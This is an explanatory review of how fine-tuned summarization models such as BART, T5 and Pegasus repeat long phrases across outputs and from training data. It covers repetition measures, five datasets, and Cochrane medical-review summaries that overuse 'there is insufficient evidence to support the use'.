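# Verbatim repetition of training phrases in fine-tuned text generators

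## What counts as verbatim repetition

Text generators fine-tuned on example texts often write the same long sequences of words for many different inputs, and many of those sequences come from the examples. When researchers study this, they count phrases such as "there is insufficient evidence to support the use". *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2023) examined six systems that write the conclusions of medical reviews. In four of them, that phrase was the most widely repeated eight-word sequence, and it appeared in up to 65% of a system's summaries. The most repeated eight-word sequence in the human-written summaries appeared in 1.5% of them.

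The reviews come from Cochrane, an organisation whose reviewers gather the studies on a medical question and judge what they jointly show. For each of about 4,600 reviews, the system's input is the abstracts of the studies that the review cites, and the target is the passage in which the reviewers state their conclusions. A human-written target like this is called a reference summary. Researchers split such a dataset into a training set, a small validation set for tuning, and a test set that they keep out of training. The system learns to imitate the reference summaries in the training set. Researchers can use those in the test set to see what people wrote for the same inputs the system is tested on.

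All six systems were trained in two rounds. Pre-training uses a very large body of general text, such as web pages and news. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples of one task, here the Cochrane pairs.

The phrase also makes a medical claim, that the studies do not justify a treatment. Wang and colleagues found that most of the long runs that recur across summaries likewise state the direction or strength of an effect, so a system that writes them by default will get facts wrong. Some reviews do end this way, so a single summary containing the phrase may be correct. The overuse shows up only when someone counts the phrase across the whole set.

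### Four kinds of repeated text

Researchers use "repetition" to mean several different things, and a method that detects or prevents one may do nothing about the others.

The best-known kind is looping, where a generator gets stuck repeating itself within a single text. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) gave a language model the start of a passage about a crater on the Moon. The model generated the sentence "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" over and over. People almost never do this. Consecutive repeated sentences make up about 0.02% of Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. To find the cause, Xu and colleagues fed the model sentences repeated by hand. After a single earlier occurrence, more than 90% of the words in the sentence had a higher probability than the first time, and further repeats raised the probability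 until it levelled off.

*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) uses a rule to prevent loops: a word's probability is set to zero whenever it would complete a three-word run already present in the summary. The rule is based on the observation that human news summaries almost never contain the same three-word run twice. It applies only within a single output, so a system that obeys it perfectly can still open 300 summaries with the same sentence.

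Copying from the input is different from repeating training phrases. A summary has to reuse some of the source's words, especially names and figures. "Extractive" summarizers only lift passages from the document, while "abstractive" ones can write their own wording but do not always do so. Wilber, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *To Point or Not to Point*, studied an abstractive model from 2017 with an explicit switch between copying a word from the article and generating one from its vocabulary. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the switch averaged 0.204, where 0 is pure copying and 1 is pure generation. In the model's summaries, 52% of the five-token runs that ended a sentence also appeared in the article, compared with 12% in the human summaries (a token here is a word or a punctuation mark). After training on BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, the same design copied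 little apart from proper names and quotations. How much a summarizer copies from its input thus depends heavily on its training examples.

Self-repetition occurs when a phrase reappears in a system's outputs for different inputs. Salkar, Trikalinos and colleagues (2022) published the first analysis of it in summarizers, *Self-Repetition in Abstractive Neural Summarizers*. They count a run of four or more words as repeated when it appears in two or more summaries. A reader who sees only one summary cannot notice this repetition. The medical phrase is self-repetition and cannot have been copied from the input, since Wang and colleagues found almost no overlap between the long repeated runs and the abstracts being summarized.

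Finally, a generator may reuse text from its training examples. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, found that GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, occasionally copied passages of more than 1,000 words verbatim from its training data. They suspect that models mostly copy text that appears many times in the training data. For instance, the Wikitext-103 dataset has 159 articles on individual years of the Boat Race, an annual rowing contest, and one 100-word passage that three models reproduced appears 56 times in the dataset.

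Research on fine-tuned generators concerns both self-repetition and the reuse of training text. These often occur together, but either can occur without the other. McCoy and colleagues distinguish them using the terms diversity (how much outputs differ from each other) and novelty (how much they differ from the training set). For example, a model that copies a different training sentence each time is diverse but not novel.

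Salkar and colleagues found something close to that second situation. A summarizer they had fine-tuned on CNN and Daily Mail articles wrote "click here for all the latest transfer news" in 73 of 11,490 summaries, and the line occurs in neither the training set nor the test set. But their search did not cover the pre-training data, which they suggest may be the source of strings like this one. A phrase described as "not in the training set" may therefore be missing only from the part of the training data that somebody searched.

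### Why researchers count long runs

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. The phrase "there is insufficient evidence to support the use" is an 8-gram containing five overlapping 4-grams, from "there is insufficient evidence" to "to support the use". Some counts treat a punctuation mark as a word. For example, the most repeated 8-gram in the Cochrane reference summaries is "the conclusions of the review once assessed" plus its full stop. Two texts that share a long run also share every shorter run inside it, so the proportion of summaries with a repeated n-gram can only fall or stay level as n grows. For the same reason, counting runs of four words or longer gives the same proportion as counting runs of exactly four.

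Shared single words are not evidence of copying, because everyone draws on the same vocabulary, and shared word pairs are not much better. McCoy and colleagues compared the 103-million-word Wikitext training set with human-written Wikipedia text from outside it. They found that 94% of the word pairs in the outside text also occurred in the training set by coincidence, as did 69% of its three-word runs. Each added word makes an accidental match less likely, and a match of eight or ten words usually means either that one text draws on another or that both follow a common formula.

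Plagiarism investigators also measure shared wording. In *Author Identification, Idiolect and Linguistic Uniqueness*, Coulthard (2004) asks how similar two student essays can be before a reader should suspect copying, and looks at the proportion of shared vocabulary and the number and length of shared phrases. Salkar and colleagues take their four-word minimum from work on plagiarism detection. That minimum is low because many four-word runs are ordinary connective English, so a match of that length is weak evidence without a comparison.

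Exact matching also understates how often a system makes the same statement. One of the six medical systems most often wrote "there is insufficient evidence to support or refute", which shares its first six words with the opening phrase, so the two match in a count of 6-grams but not in a count of 8-grams. A reworded version such as "there is a lack of evidence to support" does not match "there is insufficient evidence" at any length worth counting, although a doctor would read the two alike.

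### How the summarizers learn and how they choose words

BART, T5 and Pegasus recur in the research on self-repetition. All three date from 2019 and are small by 2026 standards. Each has an encoder, which turns the input text into an internal representation, and a decoder, which uses that representation and the text so far to write the output one token at a time. The models differ most visibly in their pre-training tasks.

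- BART learns to restore damaged documents. Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *BART*, blank out stretches of text and shuffle the sentences, and the model has to produce the whole original.
- T5 learns to fill gaps. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, illustrate this with the sentence "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week": the input lacks "for inviting" and "last", and the model has to supply only those words.
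- Pegasus learns to write missing sentences. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *PEGASUS*, remove the sentences that share the most words with the rest of a document, and the model has to generate them together as a kind of mock summary.

The models' developers also pre-trained them on different text, so a difference in behaviour between, say, BART and T5 does not show that the pre-training task caused it. Salkar and colleagues note that their own comparison does not separate the effect of the pre-training data from the effect of the model.

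Fine-tuning is much the same for all three. The model gets an article, and at each position in the reference summary, training raises the probability of the word that the human writer used next. The procedure never compares one output with another, so it does not directly penalize a model for writing the same phrase several hundred times.

A trained text generator gives a probability for each possible next word, and a decoding method turns those probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next word. Beam search extends several candidate texts at once (five in the summarization tests that Lewis and colleagues ran) and outputs the one whose words have the highest combined probability. Sampling draws the next word at random according to its probability. Engineers usually restrict or adjust the sampling. Top-k sampling allows only the k most probable words, nucleus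 sampling allows the smallest group of words whose probabilities reach a chosen total, and a low "temperature" shifts probability towards the words that were already likely.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that in open-ended writing, such as continuing a story, beam search produces loops and unrestricted sampling produces nonsense. Summarizers still usually use beam search. Holtzman and colleagues thought repetition and generic wording were less of a problem there because the input constrains the output. That is reasonable for a single summary, but the system may still repeat the same wording across summaries of different inputs.

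### Why the comparison needs human writers

The standard automatic score for summaries would not catch this behaviour. ROUGE measures the overlap in words between a generated summary and a reference. Lin, in *ROUGE*, the 2004 paper that describes the family of scores, defines ROUGE-N for a single reference as

$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\text{n-grams of the reference that also occur in the generated summary}}{\text{all n-grams of the reference}}$$

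In Lin's example, the reference text is "police killed the gunman", which contains three word pairs. The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" have opposite meanings, but each matches one pair, "the gunman", so both get a ROUGE-2 score of one third. The variant ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. It gives the first candidate 0.75 and the second 0.5.

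Every version of ROUGE compares each summary with the reference for the same input, not with the system's other summaries, so it doesn't detect phrases repeated across summaries. A stock phrase can even raise the score when the reference contains it. In the analysis by Wang and colleagues, the system that used the stock opening phrase most often ranked first of six on ROUGE. Human annotators ranked it last on how accurately it reported the direction and strength of the effect, although raters who compared whole summaries in pairs ranked it second.

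A count of phrases repeated across a system's outputs needs a human baseline, because people repeat each other too. Sports reports, court notices and scientific abstracts have set phrases, and a summarizer that never used them would read oddly. Salkar and colleagues therefore ran the same count on the human-written reference summaries. For Reddit posts, 27% of these summaries shared a run of four or more words with another one. The figures were 60% and 69% for the two news datasets, 88% for reports of medical trials, and 99% for scientific papers. A system with a rate of 80% would be much more repetitive than the human summaries of Reddit posts, but less repetitive than those of scientific papers.

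Some of that spread comes from length, since a longer text has more chances to share a phrase. Genre also matters. Human summaries of Reddit posts and BBC articles both average about 21 words, but the Reddit rate is less than half the BBC rate, even though the Reddit set is larger and should produce more matches. The medical set reaches 88% with only 466 summaries to match against. For scientific papers, the human figure is so close to 100% that Salkar and colleagues doubt whether their measure can tell a repetitive system from a normal one.

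Researchers want to know how much more a system repeats than people do when they write the same kind of text from the same inputs. McCoy and colleagues apply this reasoning to the reuse of training text, where some long matches, such as book titles, are harmless. They compare each model's text with human text from its test set and conclude that the model is not copying excessively if its text is at least as novel as the human text.

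That test is unreliable if the human text overlaps with the training data. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) reports that 13.6% of the human-written validation documents for the Pile, a large training collection, shared a run of 100 tokens with the training data, and 2.4% appeared there in full, although they were meant to be separate from it. Compared with these documents, even heavy copying by a model could look normal. The researchers also compared the models with documents written after the Pile's cutoff date and found that the models' runs of more than four tokens were less novel than people's.

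## Three summarizers compared on five datasets

Salkar and colleagues fine-tuned BART, T5 and Pegasus on five collections of human-written summaries. They ran every resulting system on test documents from all five collections and counted the long word sequences that recurred across outputs. They use "repetition score" for both a measure of a whole set of summaries and a measure of a single summary. In this report, "self-repetition rate" means the set-level score.

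### Two measures of self-repetition

The self-repetition rate is the share of summaries in a set that contain at least one run of four or more words also present in another summary of the set. The repetition score of summary number i is

$$R_i = \log\left(\sum_{k=1}^{m} N_k + 1\right)$$

where m is the number of repeated runs in that summary and N_k is the number of summaries that contain the k-th of them. A summary with no repeated run scores log(0 + 1) = 0. The logarithm keeps a few extreme summaries from dominating the results.

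Take a toy set of four summaries:

1. There is no clear evidence of benefit.
2. There is no clear evidence of harm.
3. We found no clear evidence of benefit.
4. Aspirin reduced pain in most patients.

Each of the first three shares a run of four or more words with another summary, and the aspirin summary shares none, so the self-repetition rate is 3/4, or 0.75. For the score, one has to list every repeated run. Read literally, the definition includes the shorter runs inside a longer one, which gives eight:

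| Repeated run | Found in summaries | N |
|---|---|---|
| there is no clear | 1, 2 | 2 |
| is no clear evidence | 1, 2 | 2 |
| no clear evidence of | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| clear evidence of benefit | 1, 3 | 2 |
| there is no clear evidence | 1, 2 | 2 |
| is no clear evidence of | 1, 2 | 2 |
| no clear evidence of benefit | 1, 3 | 2 |
| there is no clear evidence of | 1, 2 | 2 |

Summary 1 contains all eight runs. Their counts add up to 17, so its score, using the natural logarithm, is ln 18 = 2.89. Summary 2 contains six of the runs, with counts adding up to 13, and scores ln 14 = 2.64. Summary 3 contains three, with counts adding up to 7, and scores ln 8 = 2.08. The aspirin summary scores 0.

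The self-repetition rate does not measure how many summaries share a phrase. Suppose a system wrote "There is no clear evidence of benefit" for all of 1,000 inputs. Those seven words contain ten runs of four or more words, each present in 1,000 summaries, so every summary would score ln 10,001 = 9.2. Now suppose each of another system's 1,000 summaries shared a single four-word run with exactly one other summary. Every summary would score ln 3 = 1.1, but both systems would have a self-repetition rate of 1.

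Later papers define self-repetition differently, so their figures are not on the same scale as those of Salkar and colleagues. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) counts only four-word runs and only the *other* summaries that contain them, which would lower the toy scores to 1.79, 1.61 and 1.39. *SPA* (2026) uses the term for the proportion of repeated four-word runs in a collection.

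### The five datasets

Fine-tuning three models on five training sets gives fifteen systems, and testing each on five datasets gives 75 combinations. The five test sets contain 45,730 documents in total. Fifteen machine summaries and one human summary per document come to about 731,700. This is close to the 731,406 summaries that Salkar and colleagues analysed, so their total includes the human references.

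| Dataset | Training summaries | Test summaries | Mean words per human summary | Four-word runs in human summaries that are absent from the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 287,113 | 11,490 | 52 | 80% |
| XSum | 204,045 | 11,334 | 21 | 94% |
| Reddit | 67,198 | 16,000 | 21 | 3% |
| Scientific Papers | 203,037 | 6,440 | 163 | 81% |
| Medical trials | 3,721 | 466 | 68 | 96% |

The CNN/Daily Mail articles come from a collection that *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015) assembled to test reading comprehension. Both publishers put bullet points beside their stories, and researchers joined these to use as summaries. Some of the summaries contain leftover material from the web page. *Neural Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues, 2019) searched for links to other articles, placeholder text, stray HTML and similar flaws, and found them in 0.47% of the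 training summaries and 4.19% of the test summaries.

XSum consists of BBC articles from 2010 to 2017. *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) uses each article's opening sentence as its summary and the rest as the input. The opening sentence usually comes from the article's author and repeats little of the text below it. Systems fine-tuned on XSum and CNN/Daily Mail are still in use. *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (2026) tests BART, Pegasus and T5 on these two datasets.

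In the Scientific Papers dataset, the input is the body of a paper and the summary is its abstract. Cohan, Dernoncourt and colleagues (2018) built the dataset for *A Discourse-Aware Attention Model for Abstractive Summarization of Long Documents*, with one part from the preprint repository arXiv and one from the medical database PubMed. The test set has 6,440 papers, the same number that *GoSum* (2022) gives for the arXiv part, so the systems trained mainly on physics, mathematics and computer science. Cohan and colleagues replaced every formula with a placeholder such as "@xmath3", and these placeholders also appear in the generated summaries.

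Wallace, Saha and colleagues (2020) built the medical trials dataset, an earlier version of the Cochrane task, in *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs*. Each review covers about ten trials on average. The training set has 3,721 examples, far fewer than the other datasets have.

The Reddit summaries are the "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") lines in which people sum up their own posts. Only 3% of the four-word runs in them are missing from the post. Salkar and colleagues conclude that Reddit summaries are "particularly extractive", but a likelier explanation is that some posts still contained the line the model was supposed to write. One input printed in the paper ends with the poster's own "tl;dr:" and the sentence after it.

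### How often people and models repeat themselves

The table gives the self-repetition rate for the human references and for each model when trained and tested on the same dataset. The mean length in words is in brackets.

| Dataset | Human | BART | T5 | Pegasus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.69 (52) | 0.96 (103) | 0.90 (58) | 0.80 (53) |
| XSum | 0.60 (21) | 0.85 (19) | 0.70 (20) | 0.81 (18) |
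| Reddit | 0.27 (21) | 0.26 (20) | 0.28 (22) | 0.29 (23) |
| Scientific Papers | 0.99 (163) | 0.99 (97) | 0.99 (81) | 0.99 (97) |
| Medical trials | 0.88 (68) | 1.00 (23) | 0.96 (59) | 1.00 (40) |

On XSum and the medical trials, all three models repeat more than people do while writing fewer words. BART's 466 medical summaries are a third as long as the human ones, which gives them far fewer chances to share a phrase, yet every one shares a long run of words with another. The increase from 0.88 to 1.00 also understates the difference, since Wang and colleagues found a much wider gap on this task when they counted runs of five to ten words.

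The result for BART on CNN/Daily Mail is harder to interpret because BART's summaries were about twice as long as the journalists'. T5 and Pegasus wrote summaries of roughly human length for the same articles and still repeated training phrases at higher rates than the journalists did.

Reddit is the only dataset where the models repeat about as much as people at a rate low enough to be informative. This may be because many posts contain their own summaries. A system could then score well by copying the "tl;dr" line, and its output would be as varied as the human text. The lengths fit this explanation. Reddit-trained BART wrote about 20 words for a Reddit post but between 44 and 62 for documents from the other four datasets, which have no such line. XSum-trained BART, which had also learned from summaries of about 21 words, wrote 19 to 23 words whatever the input. Nobody has tested this explanation,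 but it is a reason not to take the Reddit row as evidence that fine-tuned models repeat no more than people in informal writing.

On Scientific Papers, the models and people all have a rate of 0.99, close to the maximum. The models used 81 to 97 words, compared with 163 for people, so the models may repeat more per word.

### Separating the model from the data

BART's rate could be high because of the model itself, its longer summaries, or the text it trained on. To separate these influences, Salkar and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the repetition scores of all 731,406 summaries. The regression predicts each score by starting from a fixed value and adding a term for each of the following: the summary's length, its writer (a person or one of the three models), the training set, the test set, and the particular pairing of training and test set. Fitting sets the starting value and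 the terms so that the predictions are as close as possible to the actual scores.

Each term is a difference from a baseline of 1.94, the value for human summaries with CNN/Daily Mail as both training and test set. BART adds 1.79 to this baseline, T5 subtracts 0.11 and Pegasus subtracts 0.02.

The score is a logarithm, so adding 1.79 to it multiplies the quantity inside the logarithm. Salkar and colleagues do not give the base, but they ran the regression in Python, where "log" normally means the natural logarithm. If so, the factor is e^1.79, or about six. For summaries of the same length and the same datasets, the sum of the N_k (plus one) would be about six times as large for BART as for the human baseline. T5 and Pegasus are level with the human baseline.

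That last result seems to conflict with the table of rates, where T5 and Pegasus repeat more than people on three datasets. Part of the explanation is that each model has only one term for all 25 combinations of training and test dataset, and in 20 of those the model is summarizing a kind of text it wasn't fine-tuned on. The training-set terms also account for some of the excess. Fine-tuning on the medical trials adds 2.28 whichever model is used, and Scientific Papers adds 1.43, while XSum adds only 0.24 and Reddit subtracts 0.37.

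Salkar and colleagues also do not say what training set they entered in the regression for the human summaries, which have none. If they entered the CNN/Daily Mail baseline, BART's full excess over people on the medical reviews is 6.48, the sum of its own term, the medical training term and the pairing term. If they treated each human summary as "trained" on its own dataset, the excess is only 1.79. The model terms are therefore safer for comparing the three models with each other than with people. BART's term is clearly the highest, by 1.90 over T5 and 1.81 over Pegasus.

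To read the effect of a dataset, one has to add up all the terms that apply. For a system trained and tested on the medical trials these are 2.28 for the training set, −0.95 for the test set and 2.41 for the pairing:

$$2.28 - 0.95 + 2.41 = 3.74$$

With natural logarithms, that is a factor of about 42 over the baseline pairing. The paper's appendix sometimes bases comparisons on the pairing term alone. For example, it describes training on medical data and testing on Reddit data, which has a pairing term of 0.40, as negligibly more repetitive than the baseline. The full sum for that case is 2.28 − 0.52 + 0.40 = 2.16, a factor of nearly nine.

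Salkar and colleagues also link repetition to more abstractive training data. The order of the training terms roughly supports this, since Reddit is lowest on both counts and the medical trials are highest. But the two datasets with the largest training terms, medical trials and Scientific Papers, are also where people repeat each other most. Five datasets are too few to tell whether abstractive summaries or stock phrases in the training text matter more.

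### BART with shorter summaries

The length term is positive, at 0.35 for each standard deviation of extra words, and BART wrote by far the longest CNN/Daily Mail summaries. Salkar and colleagues therefore reran some of the BART systems with a maximum output length of 50. The mean summary length changed in six of BART's 25 combinations of training and test data. These were all five with CNN/Daily Mail training, plus the one with training on Scientific Papers and testing on the medical trials. In these six, BART's summaries became shorter than those of both T5 and Pegasus. When BART was trained and tested on CNN/Daily Mail, the mean fell from 103 words to 37. In most of the other nineteen, BART's summaries were already about as short as the other two models' or shorter.

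The BART term fell from 1.79 to 1.60, which lowers the factor from about six to about five. The T5 and Pegasus terms barely changed, to −0.13 and −0.04. Long summaries therefore explain at most a small part of BART's repetition. The XSum and medical rows in the table of rates support this, since BART's texts there are shorter than people's but repeat more.

Nobody has established why BART behaves like this. The experiment also has only one fine-tuned system for each model and training set, so it is unclear how much the result varies by chance.

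The paper's margins of error leave out that variation between runs, and they are also too narrow because they treat 731,406 observations as independent. The 95% interval for BART, for example, runs only from 1.77 to 1.82. But the scores within one system depend on each other by construction. When a system writes the same sentence in 143 summaries, all 143 scores go up together. All sixteen summaries of each test document also share one source. The evidence about the models comes from fifteen fine-tuned systems, and treating each system as a single cluster would give much wider intervals. BART's lead is large enough that it may well survive, but the small negative terms for T5 and Pegasus don't show whether those models repeat less than people.

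### Where the repeated phrases come from

Salkar and colleagues randomly sampled 20 long runs from those that appeared in more than ten summaries, and also read through the repeated runs for ones that plainly did not belong to the subject. The examples they traced show that repeated runs can occur in the training text, but not how often, since the paper gives no total count of those that do.

The clearest case involves BART after fine-tuning on Scientific Papers. Given news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail, it wrote "this paper reports the results of an investigation" in 143 of 11,490 summaries. In one, about a killing in Calais, the phrase introduced the circumstances of the case as though the article were a research report. The phrase occurs in 2 of the 203,037 training inputs, so it is over 1,200 times as common in the summaries as in the training inputs. Shorter pieces of it occur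 more often in the training papers, so the system could have assembled it from those without relying on the two papers that contain the full phrase. The training count also excludes the papers' abstracts, which are the text the system learned to write.

Medical phrases also appear in summaries of other kinds of text. The phrase "however, there is insufficient evidence to support or refute the use" appeared in 1,086 of 6,440 summaries of scientific papers, about one in six. Salkar and colleagues do not name the system that produced them, but it had almost certainly trained on the medical trials, because the wording is that of a Cochrane conclusion. One summary, of a physics paper on the force that binds quarks, applied the phrase to "lattice simulations with @xmath3". At least for BART, the medical wording did not come from pre-training on the Cochrane abstracts themselves. Wallace and colleagues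 had searched BART's pre-training text and found none of the target summaries.

The hardest line to trace is "click here for all the latest transfer news", which Pegasus wrote after fine-tuning on CNN/Daily Mail, although that training set does not contain it. In one case the line followed a report that a young Barcelona player was about to join Stoke City. Kryściński and colleagues found links to other articles in CNN/Daily Mail reference summaries, including a football summary that ends with "READ:" and a headline. Zhang and colleagues had pre-trained versions of Pegasus on 1.5 billion articles from news and news-like websites, where such lines are common. Pegasus may have learned in fine-tuning that a football summary can end with a link, and taken the wording from pre-training. This is a guess that a search of the pre-training articles could test.

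Models trained on XSum also repeated an opening across unrelated summaries. BART began 16 summaries of CNN/Daily Mail stories with "In our series of letters from African-American journalists", followed by the name of the film-maker and columnist Farai Sevenzo. The full string is not in the XSum training set. Pegasus wrote almost the same opening for Reddit posts, with "African" in place of "African-American". Its summary of a post about a business writing class introduced a columnist reflecting on "his time at the University of Cape Town", and it produced exactly the same summary for an unrelated post. The opening reads like the standing introduction to a BBC column, and XSum's summaries are BBC introductions, so the version with "African" could well be in the training set. Salkar and colleagues report searching only for the "African-American" version.

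### Whether a change of domain raises repetition

Several of these examples come from a system working on text unlike its training data. Salkar and colleagues conclude that repetition is generally more common when the domain changes in this way. They suggest that the model may "not know what to say" and fall back on stock phrases.

Their evidence is a likelihood-ratio test comparing the regression with and without the sixteen pairing terms. The pairing terms improved the fit by more than chance would explain (p far below 0.001), which means that the effect of a training set depends on the test set. The test would give the same result whether matched pairs repeated more than mismatched ones or the pairings raised some scores and lowered others. The p-value also overstates the certainty because it assumes independent summaries.

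Adding the training, test and pairing terms for each combination gives a more direct check. In this table, 0 is the CNN/Daily Mail baseline, and the matched pairs lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right.

| Trained on | Tested on CNN/Daily Mail | Tested on XSum | Tested on Reddit | Tested on Scientific Papers | Tested on medical trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.00 | −0.37 | −0.52 | 0.55 | −0.95 |
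| XSum | 0.24 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 1.45 | 0.10 |
| Reddit | −0.37 | −0.41 | −1.60 | 0.78 | −0.92 |
| Scientific Papers | 1.43 | 1.21 | 1.40 | 2.49 | 0.03 |
| Medical trials | 2.28 | 1.84 | 2.16 | 5.73 | 3.74 |

The five matched pairs average 0.92 and the twenty mismatched pairs 0.79, so by this average a change of domain does not raise repetition overall. Comparing scores within a column is fairest because the test documents stay the same. The matched system is the least repetitive of the five on Reddit posts, the second least on CNN/Daily Mail articles, and the second most on scientific papers. On the medical trials, the matched system scores 3.74 and no other system scores above 0.10.

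The pattern across rows is steadier. Systems trained on Scientific Papers or the medical trials have the two highest repetition scores on both news datasets, Reddit and Scientific Papers. They keep using stock phrases from their training data when they summarize other kinds of documents. Systems trained on news or Reddit posts mostly do not become repetitive on unfamiliar datasets. For example, a system trained on CNN/Daily Mail repeats less on XSum or Reddit documents than on CNN/Daily Mail documents.

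The largest figure in the table, 5.73, is for a mismatched pair, the medical systems summarizing scientific papers. But N_k is a raw count of summaries, and the scientific test set is almost fourteen times the size of the medical one. If the medical systems used their stock phrases in the same share of summaries on both sets, the larger set alone would raise the score by about 2.6. The actual difference is 1.99, so these systems probably use stock phrases at least as often on medical reviews, the domain they trained on, as on scientific papers.

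## Medical review summaries traced to their training set

Salkar and colleagues' measure could show only a small difference between human and generated summaries of the medical reviews, because 88% of the human summaries share a run of four or more words with another human summary. Wang and colleagues counted longer runs on a slightly different version of the same dataset and found a much larger gap. They also searched the training summaries for the repeated runs, whereas Salkar and colleagues had traced only a few examples.

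### The shared task and the six systems

The summaries were entries in a shared task, a contest in which organisers publish a dataset and teams submit systems for it. *Overview of MSLR2022* (Wang, DeYoung and Wallace, 2022) reports that the input for a Cochrane review averaged about 2,400 words and the conclusions that systems had to imitate averaged 68. Teams could train on 3,752 reviews and tune on another 470. The data files on the Allen Institute for AI's *MSLR Shared Task* page also include the abstracts for 470 test reviews, but the organisers withheld those reviews' conclusions for scoring.

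Teams submitted six systems for the Cochrane reviews, and the organisers added four baselines. Together the ten systems produced 4,658 summaries. Wang and colleagues selected six of the ten for human judgement, leaving out three of the baselines and a system that wrote poor English.

The six differ mainly in how they handle long inputs. An encoder represents each token by mixing in information from other tokens, a process called attention. In BART every token attends to every other token, so the computation grows with the square of the input length, and the model accepts at most 1,024 tokens. That limit excludes more than half of the abstracts in an average review.

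The Longformer Encoder-Decoder (LED) avoids this limit by giving most tokens only local attention, which covers a fixed window of neighbouring tokens. A few chosen tokens get global attention, which means they attend to the whole input and every other token attends to them. They can therefore carry information between abstracts that are far apart.

- BART (baseline) is the organisers' own system, which they fine-tuned on the Cochrane reviews.
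- BART-large comes from Tangsali, Vyawahare and colleagues (2022), in *Abstractive Approaches To Multidocument Summarization Of Medical Literature Reviews*. They tried BART-large, the smaller DistilBART and a T5 model. Wang and colleagues list the entry as BART-large, but the shared task overview notes that DistilBART did best on the Cochrane reviews, so the entry may have been the smaller model.
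- LED-base-16k is a fine-tuned LED that reads up to 25 studies per review. Its team published no description.
- ITTC-1 and ITTC-2 use PRIMERA, a version of LED for summarizing several documents at once. PRIMERA gives global attention to the token that separates one document from the next.
- SciSpace first shortens the input. Shinde, Roy and Ghosal (2022), in *An Extractive-Abstractive Approach for Multi-document Summarization of Scientific Articles for Literature Review*, group the sentences of each abstract by similarity and keep at most five representative ones. BigBird-Pegasus, a Pegasus model for long inputs, then writes the summary.

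*LED down the rabbit hole* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2022) describes the two ITTC systems. The team used a tagger to find the names of patient groups, treatments and outcomes in the abstracts, and put a marker before and after each one. ITTC-1 gives global attention to the markers, and ITTC-2 gives it to the names. The team hoped this would help the model connect mentions of the same drug in different studies.

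### Repeated runs of five to ten words

Wang and colleagues calculated the self-repetition rate separately for each phrase length from five to ten words. For 10-grams, the rate is negligible in the human summaries but above 80% in some of the systems.

The 10-gram figure is surprisingly high even for a system that opens most summaries the same way. The phrase "there is insufficient evidence to support the use of" is nine words long, and the next word is usually the name of a treatment, so summaries about different treatments rarely share ten consecutive words because of this opening alone. A ten-word match usually requires a longer stock phrase or a second one. Otmakhova and colleagues noticed stock sentences in their outputs, such as "There is a need for more studies of high methodological quality", which is eleven words long and fits almost any review.

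Wang and colleagues then counted how many summaries contain each phrase. They call this a self-repetition rate too, but it is a phrase rate because it covers one phrase at a time. Some 7-grams appear in up to 70% of a system's summaries. For 8-grams, they list each system's most repeated phrase. The last column converts their percentages into numbers of summaries.

| Source | Most repeated 8-gram | Phrase rate | Summaries out of 470 |
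|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | the conclusions of the review once assessed. | 1.5% | 7 |
| LED-base-16k | there is insufficient evidence to support or refute | 9.4% | 44 |
| ITTC-1 | there is insufficient evidence to support the use | 18.7% | 88 |
| BART-large | there is insufficient evidence to support the use | 22.8% | 107 |
| SciSpace | there is insufficient evidence to support the use | 55.5% | 261 |
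| BART (baseline) | there is insufficient evidence from randomised controlled trials | 59.1% | 278 |
| ITTC-2 | there is insufficient evidence to support the use | 65.1% | 306 |

ITTC-2 used the phrase "there is insufficient evidence to support the use" in 306 of its summaries of the 470 reviews. The reviewers used it in at most seven of their own summaries of the same reviews, since no 8-gram occurs in more than seven of those.

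The human phrase is also a different kind of statement. It looks like the end of a standard caution that studies awaiting assessment may change the review's conclusions, and it makes no claim about a treatment.

The table lists only one phrase per system, so a low rate does not prove that a system's writing is varied. LED might alternate between five stock openings and still show 9.4% for the most common one. The 10-gram shares would help settle this, but Wang and colleagues plot them only as curves, and the one value they state is "over 80%" for some of the systems.

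### The disagreement with the 2022 study

Wang and colleagues present their result as a correction to Salkar and colleagues, but they misstate the earlier finding. They write that Salkar and colleagues found the amount of self-repetition "fairly consistent" between machine and human text. Salkar and colleagues in fact described system scores as "markedly higher" than human ones for the medical reviews and both news datasets, and found similar levels only for Reddit posts and scientific papers.

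In both studies, systems fine-tuned on Cochrane reviews repeat themselves more than the reviewers do. The excess looks larger in the 2023 study because most human summaries share a four-word run with another summary, while almost none share a ten-word run.

### What the search of the training summaries found

Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the long runs in the training summaries and the input abstracts. Up to 90% of a system's self-repeated runs also occur in the training summaries, while overlap with the inputs is close to zero. The low overlap with the inputs makes sense because each abstract reports one trial, and the judgement that the evidence is insufficient usually comes from a reviewer who has compared several.

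The 90% training-set share has no human baseline. Some overlap would occur without copying. A phrase found in two of the 470 test reviews would be expected in about 16 of the 3,752 training summaries if it occurred at the same rate. The human test summaries probably share most of their repeated phrases with the training set too, because Cochrane reviewers follow similar conventions. Wang and colleagues do not report that share, so it is unclear how far above normal 90% is.

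Their comparison of phrase rates is stronger evidence. They compared the rate of each repeated 7-gram in the training summaries with its rate in the human test summaries and found the two distributions very similar. A phrase that reviewers rarely use in one set is about as rare in the other. In the BART baseline's output, however, a phrase can appear at up to 500 times its training rate.

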